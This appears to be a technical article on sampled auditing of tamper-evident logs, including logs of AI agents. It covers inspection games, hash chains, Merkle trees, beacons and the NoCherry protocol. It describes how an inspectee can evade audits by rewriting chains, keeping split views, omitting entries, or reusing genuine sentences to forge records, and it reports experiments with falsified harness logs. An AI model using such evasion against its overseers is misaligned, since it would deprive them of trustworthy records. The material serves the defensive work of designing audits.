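# Auditing from tamper-evident logs with the sample drawn after the act

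## The order of events and the condition for deterrence

Auditing from a tamper-evident log checks conduct after the fact. One party, the inspectee, works under rules that it may be tempted to break, and every action it takes leaves a record in a log that nobody can alter undetected. Another party, the auditor, later reviews a random sample of the records. In the version described here, the random numbers that select the sample are generated only after the inspectee has acted and the records have become final, so while it acts, the inspectee has no list of inspections to discover, guess or steal. The inspectee may be a taxpayer, a company, an election office or an AI system. A very capable AI system could be better than any human at working out when somebody is going to check.

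### The inspection game

Game theorists call the conflict between an inspectee and an auditor an inspection game. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) traces the idea to Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963, who had Cold War arms control in mind. The inspectee chooses to violate or comply. The auditor chooses whether to inspect, but has too few resources to inspect every time. The paper gives the simplest version in four cells, with the inspectee's payoff first and the auditor's second.

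| | Auditor inspects | Auditor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee violates | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Inspectee complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the auditor always inspects, the inspectee complies, and each inspection then lowers the auditor's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so the auditor would rather stop. Once it stops, the inspectee violates, and the auditor wants to inspect again. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that when preferences form a cycle like this, the only equilibrium has both sides choosing at random, with probabilities that follow from the payoffs. With the payoffs in the table, the auditor inspects with probability 2/3 and the inspectee violates with probability 1/4. A regular schedule with the same number of inspections would do much worse, because the inspectee could predict when no inspection was due.

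The inspectee violates a quarter of the time, which is disappointing for a scheme meant to secure compliance. This happens because, at equilibrium, the inspectee is indifferent between violating and complying. Von Stengel also treats the case in which the auditor commits publicly and credibly to its random schedule in advance. The inspectee then acts legally as long as inspections remain. An auditor that announces its sampling rate and cannot secretly depart from it is in this stronger position, and it needs to know how high the rate must be to deter violations.

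### How high the audit rate must be

Let G be what the inspectee gains from a violation that escapes, and R what it loses if the auditor catches it. Compliance pays zero. Let p be the probability that the auditor draws the record of any given action. Suppose for now that a reviewer recognises every violation in a drawn record and that the penalty follows at once. A risk-neutral inspectee, one that cares only about the average outcome, expects from a violation

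(1 − p)G − pR.

Compliance is at least as good when this is zero or less. Moving pR to the other side gives (1 − p)G ≤ pR, hence G ≤ p(G + R), and so

p ≥ G/(G + R).

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, state the same condition for a data holder tempted to hide one bad item. In the table above G is 2 and R is 1, which gives the two-thirds already found. (That table also pays the auditor 1 for a catch, which is odd if the aim is compliance, but the condition uses only the inspectee's payoffs.)

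The condition is easier to use when solved for the penalty, which gives R ≥ G(1 − p)/p. The loss must be at least 9 times the gain at p = 0.10, 19 times at p = 0.05, and 99 times at p = 0.01. If a violation is worth 1,000 dollars and the auditor draws one record in ten, a loss of 9,000 dollars makes the expected profit zero, because the expected gain (0.9 × 1,000) and the expected loss (0.1 × 9,000) are both 900 dollars.

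This is why a small sample can in principle police a large log. The auditor has to work through every record in the sample but penalizes only those it catches, so a heavy penalty seems able to replace a high audit rate. But Karamuk and colleagues note that, empirically, the certainty of detection matters too, which the formula ignores. An inspectee may also have little to lose. If the largest penalty anyone can impose on it is four times the gain, no audit rate below 20 percent deters it, even if the published rules threaten more.

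R is also a net figure. The derivation assumes that an inspectee forfeits its gain when the auditor catches it. An audit after the fact will often find the gain already spent or out of reach, and in von Stengel's model, too, the inspectee keeps the rewards of earlier violations even if the inspector catches it later. If the inspectee keeps the gain, the penalty must cancel that gain before it can deter, so the gross penalty has to be 10 times the gain instead of 9 at p = 0.10, and 20 times instead of 19 at p = 0.05. The difference is small at low rates. If no penalty can outweigh the gain, no choice of p below 1 deters the violation.

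### What foresight does to an audit decided beforehand

In the condition, p is the chance of review given what the inspectee knows when it decides. Even if an auditor inspects one action in ten over the year, an inspectee who knows the schedule faces a p of one on inspection days and zero on all others.

Suppose an auditor has picked 100 of 1,000 actions in advance to inspect, and the penalty for a violation is nine times the gain, G. An inspectee that cannot tell the 100 from the rest has an expected gain of zero from violating. An inspectee that can predict all 100 complies in those, violates in the other 900, and gains 900G without being penalized. Multiplying the penalty by a thousand changes nothing, because it is never imposed. Raising the number of inspections to 500 still leaves 500 violations. All the inspections also come back clean, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the rules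 are being followed.

*In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* (Calandrino, Halderman and Felten) gives an example from elections. An adversary who knows that officials will not recount a precinct's paper ballots can have that precinct report an altered tally without fear of discovery. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues, 2017) makes the matching point that when the choice of whom to audit is random, tax evaders face a risk they can reduce but cannot eliminate.

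Randomness is not enough if the inspectee can learn the sample before acting. If the auditor draws its 100 at random on Monday and the inspectee acts on Tuesday, the scheme depends on keeping the list secret. The inspectee might read it, bribe someone for it, or infer it from the auditors' preparations. Calandrino and colleagues advise officials to generate the random value only when they need it, once no results can be changed. Nobody can profit from knowing the value by then, so officials can publish it and the scheme no longer depends on secrecy. A late draw does not stop an inspectee from predicting other things, such as which violations a reviewer would fail to recognise.

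### Six steps

The alternative to a schedule fixed in advance is a sequence of six steps, each with its own job.

1. Act. The inspectee does something. It may know the rules and the audit rate, but nothing that bears on whether this particular action will come up for review.
2. Record. The action enters the log, with enough detail for a stranger to judge it later. The auditor can never draw an action that left no record, so the log must be complete as well as accurate.
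3. Commit. The inspectee publishes a short value that fixes every record in the log without revealing any of them. From here on, a changed record no longer matches.
4. Draw. A fresh random value selects m of the N records. Neither side may be able to predict or steer it, and anyone must be able to repeat the selection and get the same m.
5. Review. The inspectee hands over the drawn records, and the auditor checks that they match the published value and then whether they show a violation.
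6. Sanction. The loss R falls on a party that can bear it. The auditor therefore has to know who stands behind the log, and the loss must still matter to the inspectee when it finally arrives.

Two parts of this order matter most. The draw must come after the act, or the problem of the perfect predictor returns. It must also come after the commitment, or the inspectee can wait to see which records the auditor wants and alter only those. In an election the two requirements are nearly the same, because the dishonest act is often the report itself. Calandrino and colleagues warn that an adversary who already knew the sample could misreport only the tallies that nobody will examine. A running log is harder to secure because time passes between an action and the commitment that covers it, and in that interval the inspectee can rewrite the record without leaving a mismatch.

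Completeness is the weakest of the demands on the list because no later step can correct an omission. Karamuk and colleagues state plainly that sampling committed items shows the quality of those items but not whether the holder left anything out. They leave that question to procedures outside their protocol, as election auditors leave it to a separate compliance audit.

### Tamper-evident records, hashes, signatures and commitments

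A tamper-evident record can be altered, but only in ways that can be detected, whereas a tamper-proof record could not be altered at all. Ordinary computer logs are neither. Kroll and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a log can rewrite it, like any other file, to describe events that never happened, and that intruders commonly do so to hide their activity. The usual defence is to restrict access or to send log entries to a separate, guarded machine. Both measures try to prevent tampering, but they depend on the guard and are awkward when the inspectee runs the machines.

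Tamper evidence requires only that changes to the log be detectable, so the inspectee may keep the log on its own disks and be able to change it. This is often enough for deterrence, because the auditor can treat a mismatch as a violation in itself. But detecting a change doesn't restore the original record, so the penalty for missing or mismatched records must be set beforehand and be at least as severe as the penalty for the worst violation they might conceal. Otherwise a guilty inspectee would destroy the record and accept the smaller penalty.

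The main tool is the hash. A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short string of fixed length, which serves as a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same string, and the slightest change gives one that looks unrelated. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), a document on choosing committee members by lot, shows this with a hash function called MD5. It hashes one line of lottery results several times, changing only a counter attached to the line. With the counter at 0 the hash begins 990DD0A5, and with the counter at 1 it begins 3691E55C. The protocol of Karamuk and colleagues uses a stronger function, SHA-256, whose output is always 256 bits long. Its security rests on the assumption that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, or a substitute for a given input that hashes to the same value.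 If that holds, anyone who has kept the hash of a record can later tell whether the record has changed.

A hash identifies a document, but identifying its author takes a digital signature. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key and the document to compute a string that nobody else could have produced, and anyone can check it with the public key. An inspectee that has signed its log cannot later claim that someone else wrote it. However, a signature does not make a statement true. In Karamuk and colleagues' protocol, independent servers sign receipts stating when a commitment reached them, and a server that lies about the time still produces a valid signature. The signature on a log entry is likewise valid even if the entry was false when the inspectee wrote it.

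A commitment is a short published value, usually a hash, that fixes some data without revealing it. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a document in a sealed envelope, which others cannot read and the person who sealed it cannot change. Unlike an envelope, the value needs no guarding and can be given to anyone. The committer later reveals the data and an opening key, which anyone can check against the published value.

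A hash alone would commit the inspectee to a record but might not hide its contents. If a record can contain only "approved" or "refused", an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches. Karamuk and colleagues therefore include a secret random 32-byte string, called a salt, in the hash of each item. The salt prevents this guessing, and revealing it later opens that item without opening the others. To cover a whole log, the inspectee lists the commitments to the individual records and hashes the list, so changing any record changes the final hash.

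Commitments have two gaps that procedure must fill. First, a commitment means little without a reliable date, so Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing it somewhere like a newspaper or the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. Second, a committer can publish a value that it is unable or unwilling to open, in which case an observer knows that it has misbehaved but not how. Kroll and colleagues would let the oversight body assume the worst, as American courts may when a litigant has deliberately lost electronic evidence. Similarly, Karamuk and colleagues count a drawn item as failed if the holder does not open it.

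### Fixing the population first: a short history

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, chooses the ten voting members of its nominations committee by lot each year. Eastlake's Request for Comments (RFC) 3797, published in June 2004, describes the method and its history. According to that history, a member of the clergy drew the names from a receptacle for the first three years from 1993, and the chair's spouse drew them the next year. An algorithm replaced these draws in 1997. The organiser publishes a numbered list of eligible volunteers, about 100 of them in the years before 2004, and names public random sources that do not yet have results, preferably government lotteries. Once the results are out, anyone can hash them and derive the ten names. In Eastlake's example there are 25 volunteers. Dividing the first hash by 25 and adding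 one to the remainder gives 17, so volunteer 17 is selected.

The numbering of the published list must never change. If someone on it turns out to be ineligible, the organiser leaves the name in and skips it if it is drawn, because removing it would shorten the list and could change every selection. RFC 3797 is informational and, according to its first page, does not specify a standard, although people often call it one. Eastlake (2023) wrote a draft successor with the same title, aiming for the higher status of Best Current Practice.

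Election officials arrived at the same order because they needed to check voting machines against paper ballots. In 2006, Cordero, Wagner and Dill proposed using dice to select the sample. As Calandrino and colleagues describe the method, officials number the precincts or machines and roll a ten-sided die once for each digit, so rolls of 7, 3, 2 and 3 select unit 7,323. They repeat the process for each additional unit. Cordero reported that some officials embraced the dice, while others feared an association with gambling.

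Calandrino and colleagues objected to selecting units directly with dice, because someone who can stop a single die from landing below five can safely falsify every unit whose digits are all below five, such as 1,420. They preferred to use dice only for a seed, a short random number that a public formula expands into as many selections as the audit needs. Rivest (2008), in *A “Sum of Square Roots” (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits*, offered a simple formula of this kind. Officials roll fifteen dice at a public ceremony, the formula turns the seed and a precinct's number into a value between 0 and 1, and in a 5 percent audit they examine every precinct whose value is 0.05 or less. But Rescorla (2009), in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*, showed that the small seeds people naturally choose give an attacker an advantage.

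Some places now use dice routinely. Pennsylvania rolls them for its risk-limiting audit, a review of ballots designed to give statistical confidence that the declared outcome was right. Votebeat (2022) reported that 2022 was the first year in which all 67 counties had to take part in such an audit before certifying their results, and that state employees took turns rolling the dice. The procedure in Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania’s election audit starts with a roll of the dice* (2023) uses 20 ten-sided dice. Staff enter the resulting number into a program called Arlo, which selects batches of ballots for county auditors to count by hand.

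Kroll and colleagues applied these tools to decisions made by software. Their case study is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, in which a computer picks who may apply for a limited number of visas. An agency would first commit to its program and data. The seed would then come from dice, lottery balls or a randomness beacon (a public service that issues fresh random values on a schedule), and anyone entitled to look could use it to replay the decision. The seed feeds the decision itself, so the proposal is related to the late audit draw but is not an instance of it. They also noted that the order matters more for computers than for lottery machines, because a program can run through millions of draws in minutes until it finds one its operator likes, while a tumbler yields only a few an hour.

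These precedents show that strangers can agree on a population, wait for a random value that none of them controls, and check the selection afterwards. None of them tests the condition p ≥ G/(G + R). The IETF wanted to protect its organisers from charges of favouritism, election audits are meant to detect wrong outcomes, and Kroll and colleagues worry about rigged decisions.

NoCherry, a protocol by Karamuk and colleagues, combines these parts into an audit. One intended use is for private test sets that measure AI systems, where the owner has a motive to show outsiders only its best items. The owner commits to every item and registers the commitment with several independent servers. A beacon value that appears seconds later determines which items the owner must reveal. Karamuk and colleagues have run the protocol with three servers on a local test bed but have not yet reported measurements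 from a real deployment.

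## Fixing the record so that later changes show

Karamuk and colleagues hash a list of commitments, which fixes a finished collection with one short value. A log is harder to handle because it keeps growing, and because an auditor who has drawn a few records wants to check them without fetching the commitments to all the others. Cryptographers have met both needs with a few related constructions that use little more than a hash function.

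### From a chain to a tree

In a hash chain, each new hash covers the new entry together with the hash before it. Write X1, X2 and so on for the entries, H for the hash function, and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. Then

C1 = H(X1), C2 = H(C1 ‖ X2), C3 = H(C2 ‖ X3),

and so on up to C8 in a log of eight entries. If someone later changes X3, C3 comes out differently, and so does every value from C4 to C8. Deleting an entry or swapping two has the same effect. Anyone who kept C8 can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log.

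Adding an entry takes a single hash, but checking one takes much more work. To confirm that X3 belongs to the log that C8 fixes, the auditor has to recompute the chain from C3 to C8, which requires every entry in between. An auditor with a random sample would have to start at the earliest record drawn, usually close to the beginning of the log, and work through nearly everything after it.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing in pairs.

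```
                      root
               /                \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The bottom row holds the hashes of the eight entries, and each value above that row is the hash of the two values directly below it, so h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4). The root, at the top, commits the inspectee to the whole log. If the auditor holds the root and draws entry 3, the inspectee hands over the entry and three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes the entry to get h3, hashes h3 with h4 to get h34, hashes h12 with h34 to get h1234, and hashes h1234 with h5678. If the result matches the root, entry 3 is the one the inspectee committed to. To pass off a different entry, the inspectee would have to find two inputs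 with the same hash.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. The proof needs three hashes for a log of eight entries, 20 for a million, and 27 for 80 million.

### Showing that today's log extends yesterday's

A Merkle root describes the log at one moment. If the log had three entries yesterday and has eight today, the auditor has two different roots and cannot tell from the roots alone whether the first three entries are still the same. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) solves this problem with the history tree, a Merkle tree from which anyone can reconstruct earlier roots by treating later entries as blank.

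Write ∅ for a blank. Leaving out some labels that mark the levels of the tree, the two roots are

yesterday: H( H( h12 ‖ H(h3 ‖ ∅) ) ‖ ∅ )

today: H( H( h12 ‖ H(h3 ‖ h4) ) ‖ h5678 )

The inspectee supplies four hashes: h12, h3, h4 and h5678. The auditor recomputes yesterday's root from h12 and h3, and today's root from all four hashes. If both roots match the values the auditor holds, the first three entries are the same in both logs, because both calculations used the same h12 and h3. If the inspectee had altered entry 2 overnight, it would need one value of h12 that fits both the old entry and the new one. Crosby and Wallach call this an incremental proof, and they call the proof that one entry is present a membership proof.

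The saving is trivial with eight entries, but in their measurements the incremental proof took about 2,500 bytes even when the two roots were about two million events apart. With a hash chain, the auditor would have had to go through all two million events.

The history tree also makes it safe to skip entries. The hashes higher in the tree fix even the entries that the auditor has never looked at, so an alteration to one of them will show if a later draw selects it. But Crosby and Wallach insist that auditing is still necessary. If the log's keeper knows that nobody will ever check a particular root, it can tamper with whatever that root was supposed to fix. Knowing in advance what will go unchecked is therefore as dangerous here as it is with inspections, and every root needs some chance of being checked.

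### How fast the constructions run

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on system messages from thirteen servers in their department, replayed twenty times to make a log of 80 million events. A proof for a randomly chosen event took about 3 kilobytes, while they estimate that a hash chain might take 800 megabytes. On one core of a 2.4 GHz processor, the prototype added 1,750 events a second, and signing a new root after each event took up 83 percent of the work. They estimated that it could add 10,500 events a second if other processors did the signing.

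The prototype produced 8,600 membership proofs a second for recent events, which were already in memory. For events picked at random from the whole log, it produced only 32 a second because it had to fetch them from disk. A random audit would run at this slower rate, but proofs for 1,000 drawn records would still have taken only about half a minute.

These figures are now out of date, and the prototype used SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers have since found collisions. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a Merkle-tree pipeline that takes in more than 130,000 entries a second on one workstation, though the entries were synthetic. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents NITRO, a logging system that runs inside the Linux kernel, and claims that it remains practical under high load. The tests measured different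 tasks, so their results do not establish a trend, but hashing speed is unlikely to limit an audit.

### Forward integrity

Some loggers are honest at first, but an intruder later takes them over. Bellare and Yee (2001) address this problem in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (first version 1998). They aim for forward integrity, which protects entries made before the break-in but not later ones.

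The usual method attaches a tag to each entry, computed from the entry and a secret key. After each entry, the logger replaces the key with a hash of itself and erases the old one. A verifier who has kept the first key safe can recompute the whole sequence of keys and check every tag. An intruder who takes over the logger just before entry 500 finds only the current key. Since nobody can run the hash backwards, the intruder cannot produce valid tags for entries 1 to 499, but can forge any entry from 500 on.

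Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a scheme with the same boundary that needs little computation and also keeps the intruder from reading the earlier entries. The logging service of systemd, a component of many Linux systems, can seal its journal using the same idea. But TII's *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs*, a design note from a technology institute in Abu Dhabi, warns that an attacker can still delete the entire journal, and says that forwarding copies to another machine mitigates this.

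Forward integrity requires that the logger be run honestly at first. An inspectee that runs the logger from the start can keep a copy of the first key instead of erasing it, and can then rewrite any part of the log undetected. The method is more useful when someone else sets up the logging machine and the danger is that an AI system will gain control of it partway through a task. The system could not then rewrite the record of what it did before taking control without being detected.

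Reports of perfect tamper detection often depend on who holds the key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a chained log for AI agents in which each tag requires a secret key. Its test applied five kinds of tampering, 100 times each, to logs of ten entries, and the verifier detected all 500 attempts. The simulated attacker never had the key, which would have made it possible to recompute every tag after the altered entry.

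### Why a log in the inspectee's own hands proves little

A plain hash chain has no secret key, so whoever holds it can rebuild it at any time. The inspectee can alter entry 3, recompute C3 to C8, and present the new chain, in which every link fits. At 130,000 entries a second, rebuilding a log of a million entries takes about eight seconds. Signatures don't prevent this, because the inspectee can sign the new version. Only someone who kept the old C8 can detect the change.

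The inspectee can also keep two versions from the start. It might show a regulator a log without entry 3 and show a business partner the real one. Both logs pass every internal check. If the inspectee keeps extending both, it can keep proving to each auditor that the log that auditor sees has only grown. Cryptographers call this a split view, or equivocation. The two auditors can detect the fraud only by comparing roots.

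Drawing the sample late makes a second version of the log more useful to the inspectee, who can keep two roots unpublished, wait for the random value, and then present the log whose drawn records look better. The auditor therefore needs exactly one root for each period, fixed before the draw, and must prevent the inspectee from making several commitments and choosing among them.

The remedy is to place each root where the inspectee cannot change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log kept within the operator's own domain may be tamper-evident but still leaves everyone trusting the operator. There are several ways to bring in outsiders:

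- Independent witnesses keep the roots they have seen and compare them. Crosby and Wallach have the parties that submit events pass each root on to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. A witness can also refuse to countersign a new root until it has an incremental proof from the last one, and it never needs to read an entry.
- The inspectee publishes its roots at set times in one place that every auditor reads, so it cannot show different roots to different people.
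- An outside service anchors the root by recording it with a date. This may be a timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time, or a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite.

Witnesses and anchors do not close the gap between an action and its commitment, so the inspectee has to submit its roots often.

Certificate Transparency is the best-known deployed example. When a browser connects to a website, it relies on a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. A mistaken or compromised authority can issue a certificate to an impostor. Certificate Transparency therefore collects certificates in public, append-only Merkle trees. Log operators sign the trees' roots, and anyone can ask for proof that a certificate is present or that entries have only been added to a log. Site owners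 can search the logs for certificates they never ordered.

The major browsers reject certificates without a log operator's signed promise to log them. An authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but it would be nearly useless. This is an unusually strong defense against omitted entries, and an auditor can copy it wherever an action needs somebody else's cooperation to take effect. For instance, a bank could refuse payments that lack a log receipt. The method doesn't work for the many actions that need no such cooperation.

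### Agent Flight Recorder

Recent designs for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by calling software tools, keep these constructions and pay more attention to what an entry contains. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, record eight things about each action:

1. the action the model proposed, with its arguments;
2. the rules that checked it, and their verdicts;
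3. any human approval, including who gave it and what they saw;
4. the command that actually ran;
5. its effects, such as a returned value or an error;
6. the documents and earlier outputs the agent relied on, and whether it was working in a test or a live environment;
7. the versions of the code in use;
8. the agent that delegated the task, if there was one.

They deliberately leave out the model's written reasoning because they consider it unstable across model versions, and they also cite privacy, intellectual property and contractual restrictions. A reviewer can therefore see what the agent proposed and did, but has to infer why.

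A hash chain links the log entries, which are grouped into epochs of a hundred in the standard setting. The entries in each epoch become the leaves of a Merkle tree. The published value for an epoch is H(M ‖ R′), where M is the root of its tree and R′ is the previous epoch's published value, so a missing epoch leaves a visible gap. Only this 32-byte value and a pointer to its predecessor go onto a public blockchain. The contents are stored elsewhere, encrypted with a different key for each event. In a sampled audit, the operator could decrypt the drawn records and keep the rest encrypted, though anyone who obtains the key for an epoch can read the whole epoch. If the operator loses the records and nobody has a copy, the published value shows only that a log existed.

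Bindschaedler and colleagues tested tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. With the hash chain alone, the verifier detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no later entry could reveal the break. With the Merkle trees added, it detected them there too. The verifier detected none of the forked logs until the researchers compared them with values already on the blockchain, and then it detected all ten. The tests produced no false alarms.

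Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because it closed an epoch, which required a signature. These delays are short compared with most tool calls. Most of the testing used synthetic events, and the five real traces from a coding agent contained only 38 events in total.

The paper also measures 100 transactions on a test network and projects the cost of anchoring 100,000 events. The projection assumes one event a second, a fixed price for the currency and low fees on a secondary network that settles on Ethereum.

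| Events per anchor | Longest wait for an anchor | Cost for 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 |

On Ethereum itself, the middle row would cost $6,885. A shorter wait between anchors leaves less time to rewrite entries, but an operator may delay an anchor on purpose, so somebody has to check that anchors arrive on time.

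None of this requires a blockchain. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues' comparison, write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor. They favour a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that have no intermediary they both trust. Most inspectees and auditors could agree on a timestamping service or a few witnesses in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test these alternatives alongside their own system.

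### Integrity, completeness and truthfulness

An auditor wants three things from a log, and an inspectee can violate each in a different way.

| Property | Meaning | How an inspectee violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The entry is the same one that went in | Alters the entry after committing to it |
| Completeness | Every relevant action has an entry | Acts and writes nothing |
| Truthfulness | The entry describes what happened | Writes a false entry at the time |

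Hashes, signatures and anchors protect a log's integrity by exposing later changes. They cannot show that an entry was false from the beginning or that an action was never recorded, for example because it bypassed the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

Auditors of company accounts have long treated these questions separately. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that an international auditing standard distinguishes occurrence, meaning that the recorded events took place, from completeness, meaning that the record includes every event.

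Zhao and colleagues also prove that no check of the inspectee's own log can establish that the log is complete. Suppose an agent may send emails only with a person's approval. In one case it sends emails a and b, both approved. In another it sends a, b and an unapproved email, c, but leaves c out of its log. The two logs are identical, as are their hashes, signatures and anchored roots, so any procedure that reads only the log must give the same result in both cases. If the result is that the agent followed the rules, it is wrong in the second case. A sound procedure must therefore leave open whether the agent followed them.

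Despite the proof, an auditor can use such logs to establish a violation. A single authentic entry is enough if the record of approvals is complete and contains no approval for the logged action. To establish compliance, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unrecorded violation.

A hash also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a harness, the software that runs an AI model, carries out its tool calls and logs what happened. They added a hash chain to a coding harness's log, then made the harness write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

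Careful reading did little to reveal omissions. When Dai and colleagues asked a strong AI model whether such records were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, too small a difference to show that it could tell them apart. A second model rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones.

Omissions also happen without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found replies missing for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. They also had a language model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

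### Records the inspectee does not write

Checking that a log is complete and truthful requires a second account of the same events, written by someone else. Zhao and colleagues give an example, constructed for teaching without running an agent, in which a firm's agent sends external emails through a mail gateway run by another team. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four. The discrepancy shows the auditor that something is missing and where to look next, but not who is to blame. The log may have lost an entry, the agent may have sent the email by another route, or a person may have used the same account.

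Dai and colleagues built a more thorough version. A program outside the harness recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, and separately recorded which processes started and which files changed. They then compared this ledger with the harness's record. Events missing from the record had been omitted, and entries with no match in the ledger had been invented or altered. The comparison exposed all 28 false records that had passed the hash-chain check.

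The comparison also worked on unfamiliar records. For 84 runs with a model from another company, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules of comparison before any of the records existed. Their method found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarm about invented or changed text in the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, which allowed only the exceptions the researchers had listed beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because a run's final tool output never goes back to the model and so is missing from the ledger of model traffic. The same gap explains one of the two alterations that the later test missed. Each record format needs its own rules, which must be written before the audit.

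An inspectee that knows the rules will look for gaps in them. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to insert false text into honest records. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded, because the rule checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger, not how often. A stricter rule blocked all 50 attempts in the next round but also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness.

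The second account is only as independent as the party that keeps it. In the experiment, the operator ran both the harness and the ledger, and so could have altered both. But the company that supplied the model had its own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and these matched the ledger byte for byte. An auditor who can obtain such copies can check the ledger against a record the operator doesn't control.

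Who counts as an outsider depends on the inspectee. If the inspectee is the company that runs an agent, its harness belongs to the inspectee too, so the auditor needs the model supplier, a bank or a mail provider as the second writer. If the inspectee is the AI model itself, a harness that the model cannot modify may serve as the second writer.

The condition for deterrence also applies to omissions, where p is the chance that a cross-check exposes the missing entry and R is the penalty for omitting it. If p is too low, the inspectee will leave its violations out of the log, however large the sample is. Computers can compare two logs entry by entry, so a cross-check can cover every entry instead of a sample. But it cannot expose an action that avoided every recording point.

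The best protection against such actions is a gateway that every consequential action has to pass through. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running it on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is executing, so that an auditor does not have to take the operator's word that the recorder was on. They have not built this, and they note that a stolen hardware key or a channel outside the protected system would defeat it.

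Truthfulness is harder still, because two independent records can contain the same false information. In another of Dai and colleagues' experiments, a small program changed the output of a failed software test to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record, so the ledger of model traffic also contained the false result. The separate record of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it had stored the test program's exit code, which showed the failure. It had not stored the program's full output, so false output about anything the exit code doesn't reflect would have gone unnoticed.

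Some facts leave no trace for a second writer to record. In the email example, the gateway can confirm that the attachment that left the firm was the one a person approved, but not whether that person had read it.

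## Drawing the sample from randomness that did not yet exist

Drawing the sample after the act protects an audit only if the inspectee cannot predict the random value. If it can, it effectively knows the inspection schedule, however well the log is secured.

### What the random value must satisfy

*SoK* (Raikwar and Gligoroski, 2022), a survey of randomness beacons that several operators run together, defines four properties that a beacon needs. Unpredictability means that someone who knows every past value and the beacon's current state has only a negligible chance of computing a value two or more rounds ahead. Bias resistance means that no participant or coalition can influence future values. Public verifiability means that any outsider can check a published value, and availability means that nobody can stop new values from appearing.

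An audit needs all four. The value must stay unpredictable until the inspectee has committed, so that a leak can't guide its actions or tell it which records to falsify. Bias resistance is also necessary, because a party that can reject a value it dislikes and force another draw can influence the sample without predicting it. Without public verifiability, the auditor could invent a value that picks the records it wants. The inspectee must also be unable to stop the beacon, since that would stop the audit. Karamuk and colleagues also require that each round have only one valid value and that rounds follow a public schedule, so that everyone knows in advance which round's value will count.

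### NoCherry step by step

NoCherry, the protocol by Karamuk and colleagues, meets these requirements with a public beacon called drand, which issues a value every three seconds. Suppose an inspectee has 1,000 records and has agreed to a 10 percent sample. Round 5000 of the beacon is due at 12:00:00, round 5001 at 12:00:03 and round 5002 at 12:00:06.

1. Commit. The inspectee hashes each record with its own secret salt and lists the 1,000 results. It adds the sampling rate, the beacon it will use and the number of the current round, here 5000, and signs the whole. The round number it has signed is the anchor round, a. The hash of the signed document, h, identifies the commitment.
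2. Register. The inspectee sends the commitment to several independent servers at once. Each server notes the arrival time on its own clock. It refuses a commitment whose anchor lies in the future, and it refuses one that arrives when round a + 2 is a second or less away. With a second's allowance for clock error at the start as well, the servers in the example accept from 11:59:59 until just before 12:00:05.
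3. Draw. At 12:00:06 the beacon publishes the value for round 5002, which is a + 2.
4. Select. Each server computes the sample from the beacon value and h, and signs a receipt containing the commitment, its arrival time and the selected records.
5. Reveal. The inspectee hands over the selected records with their salts. It may add others voluntarily, but has to label them separately.
6. Verify. The auditor checks the signatures, the arrival time and the beacon value, computes the sample again, and checks that each revealed record matches its hash. If the inspectee reveals 99 of the 100 selected records, the missing one counts as a failure.

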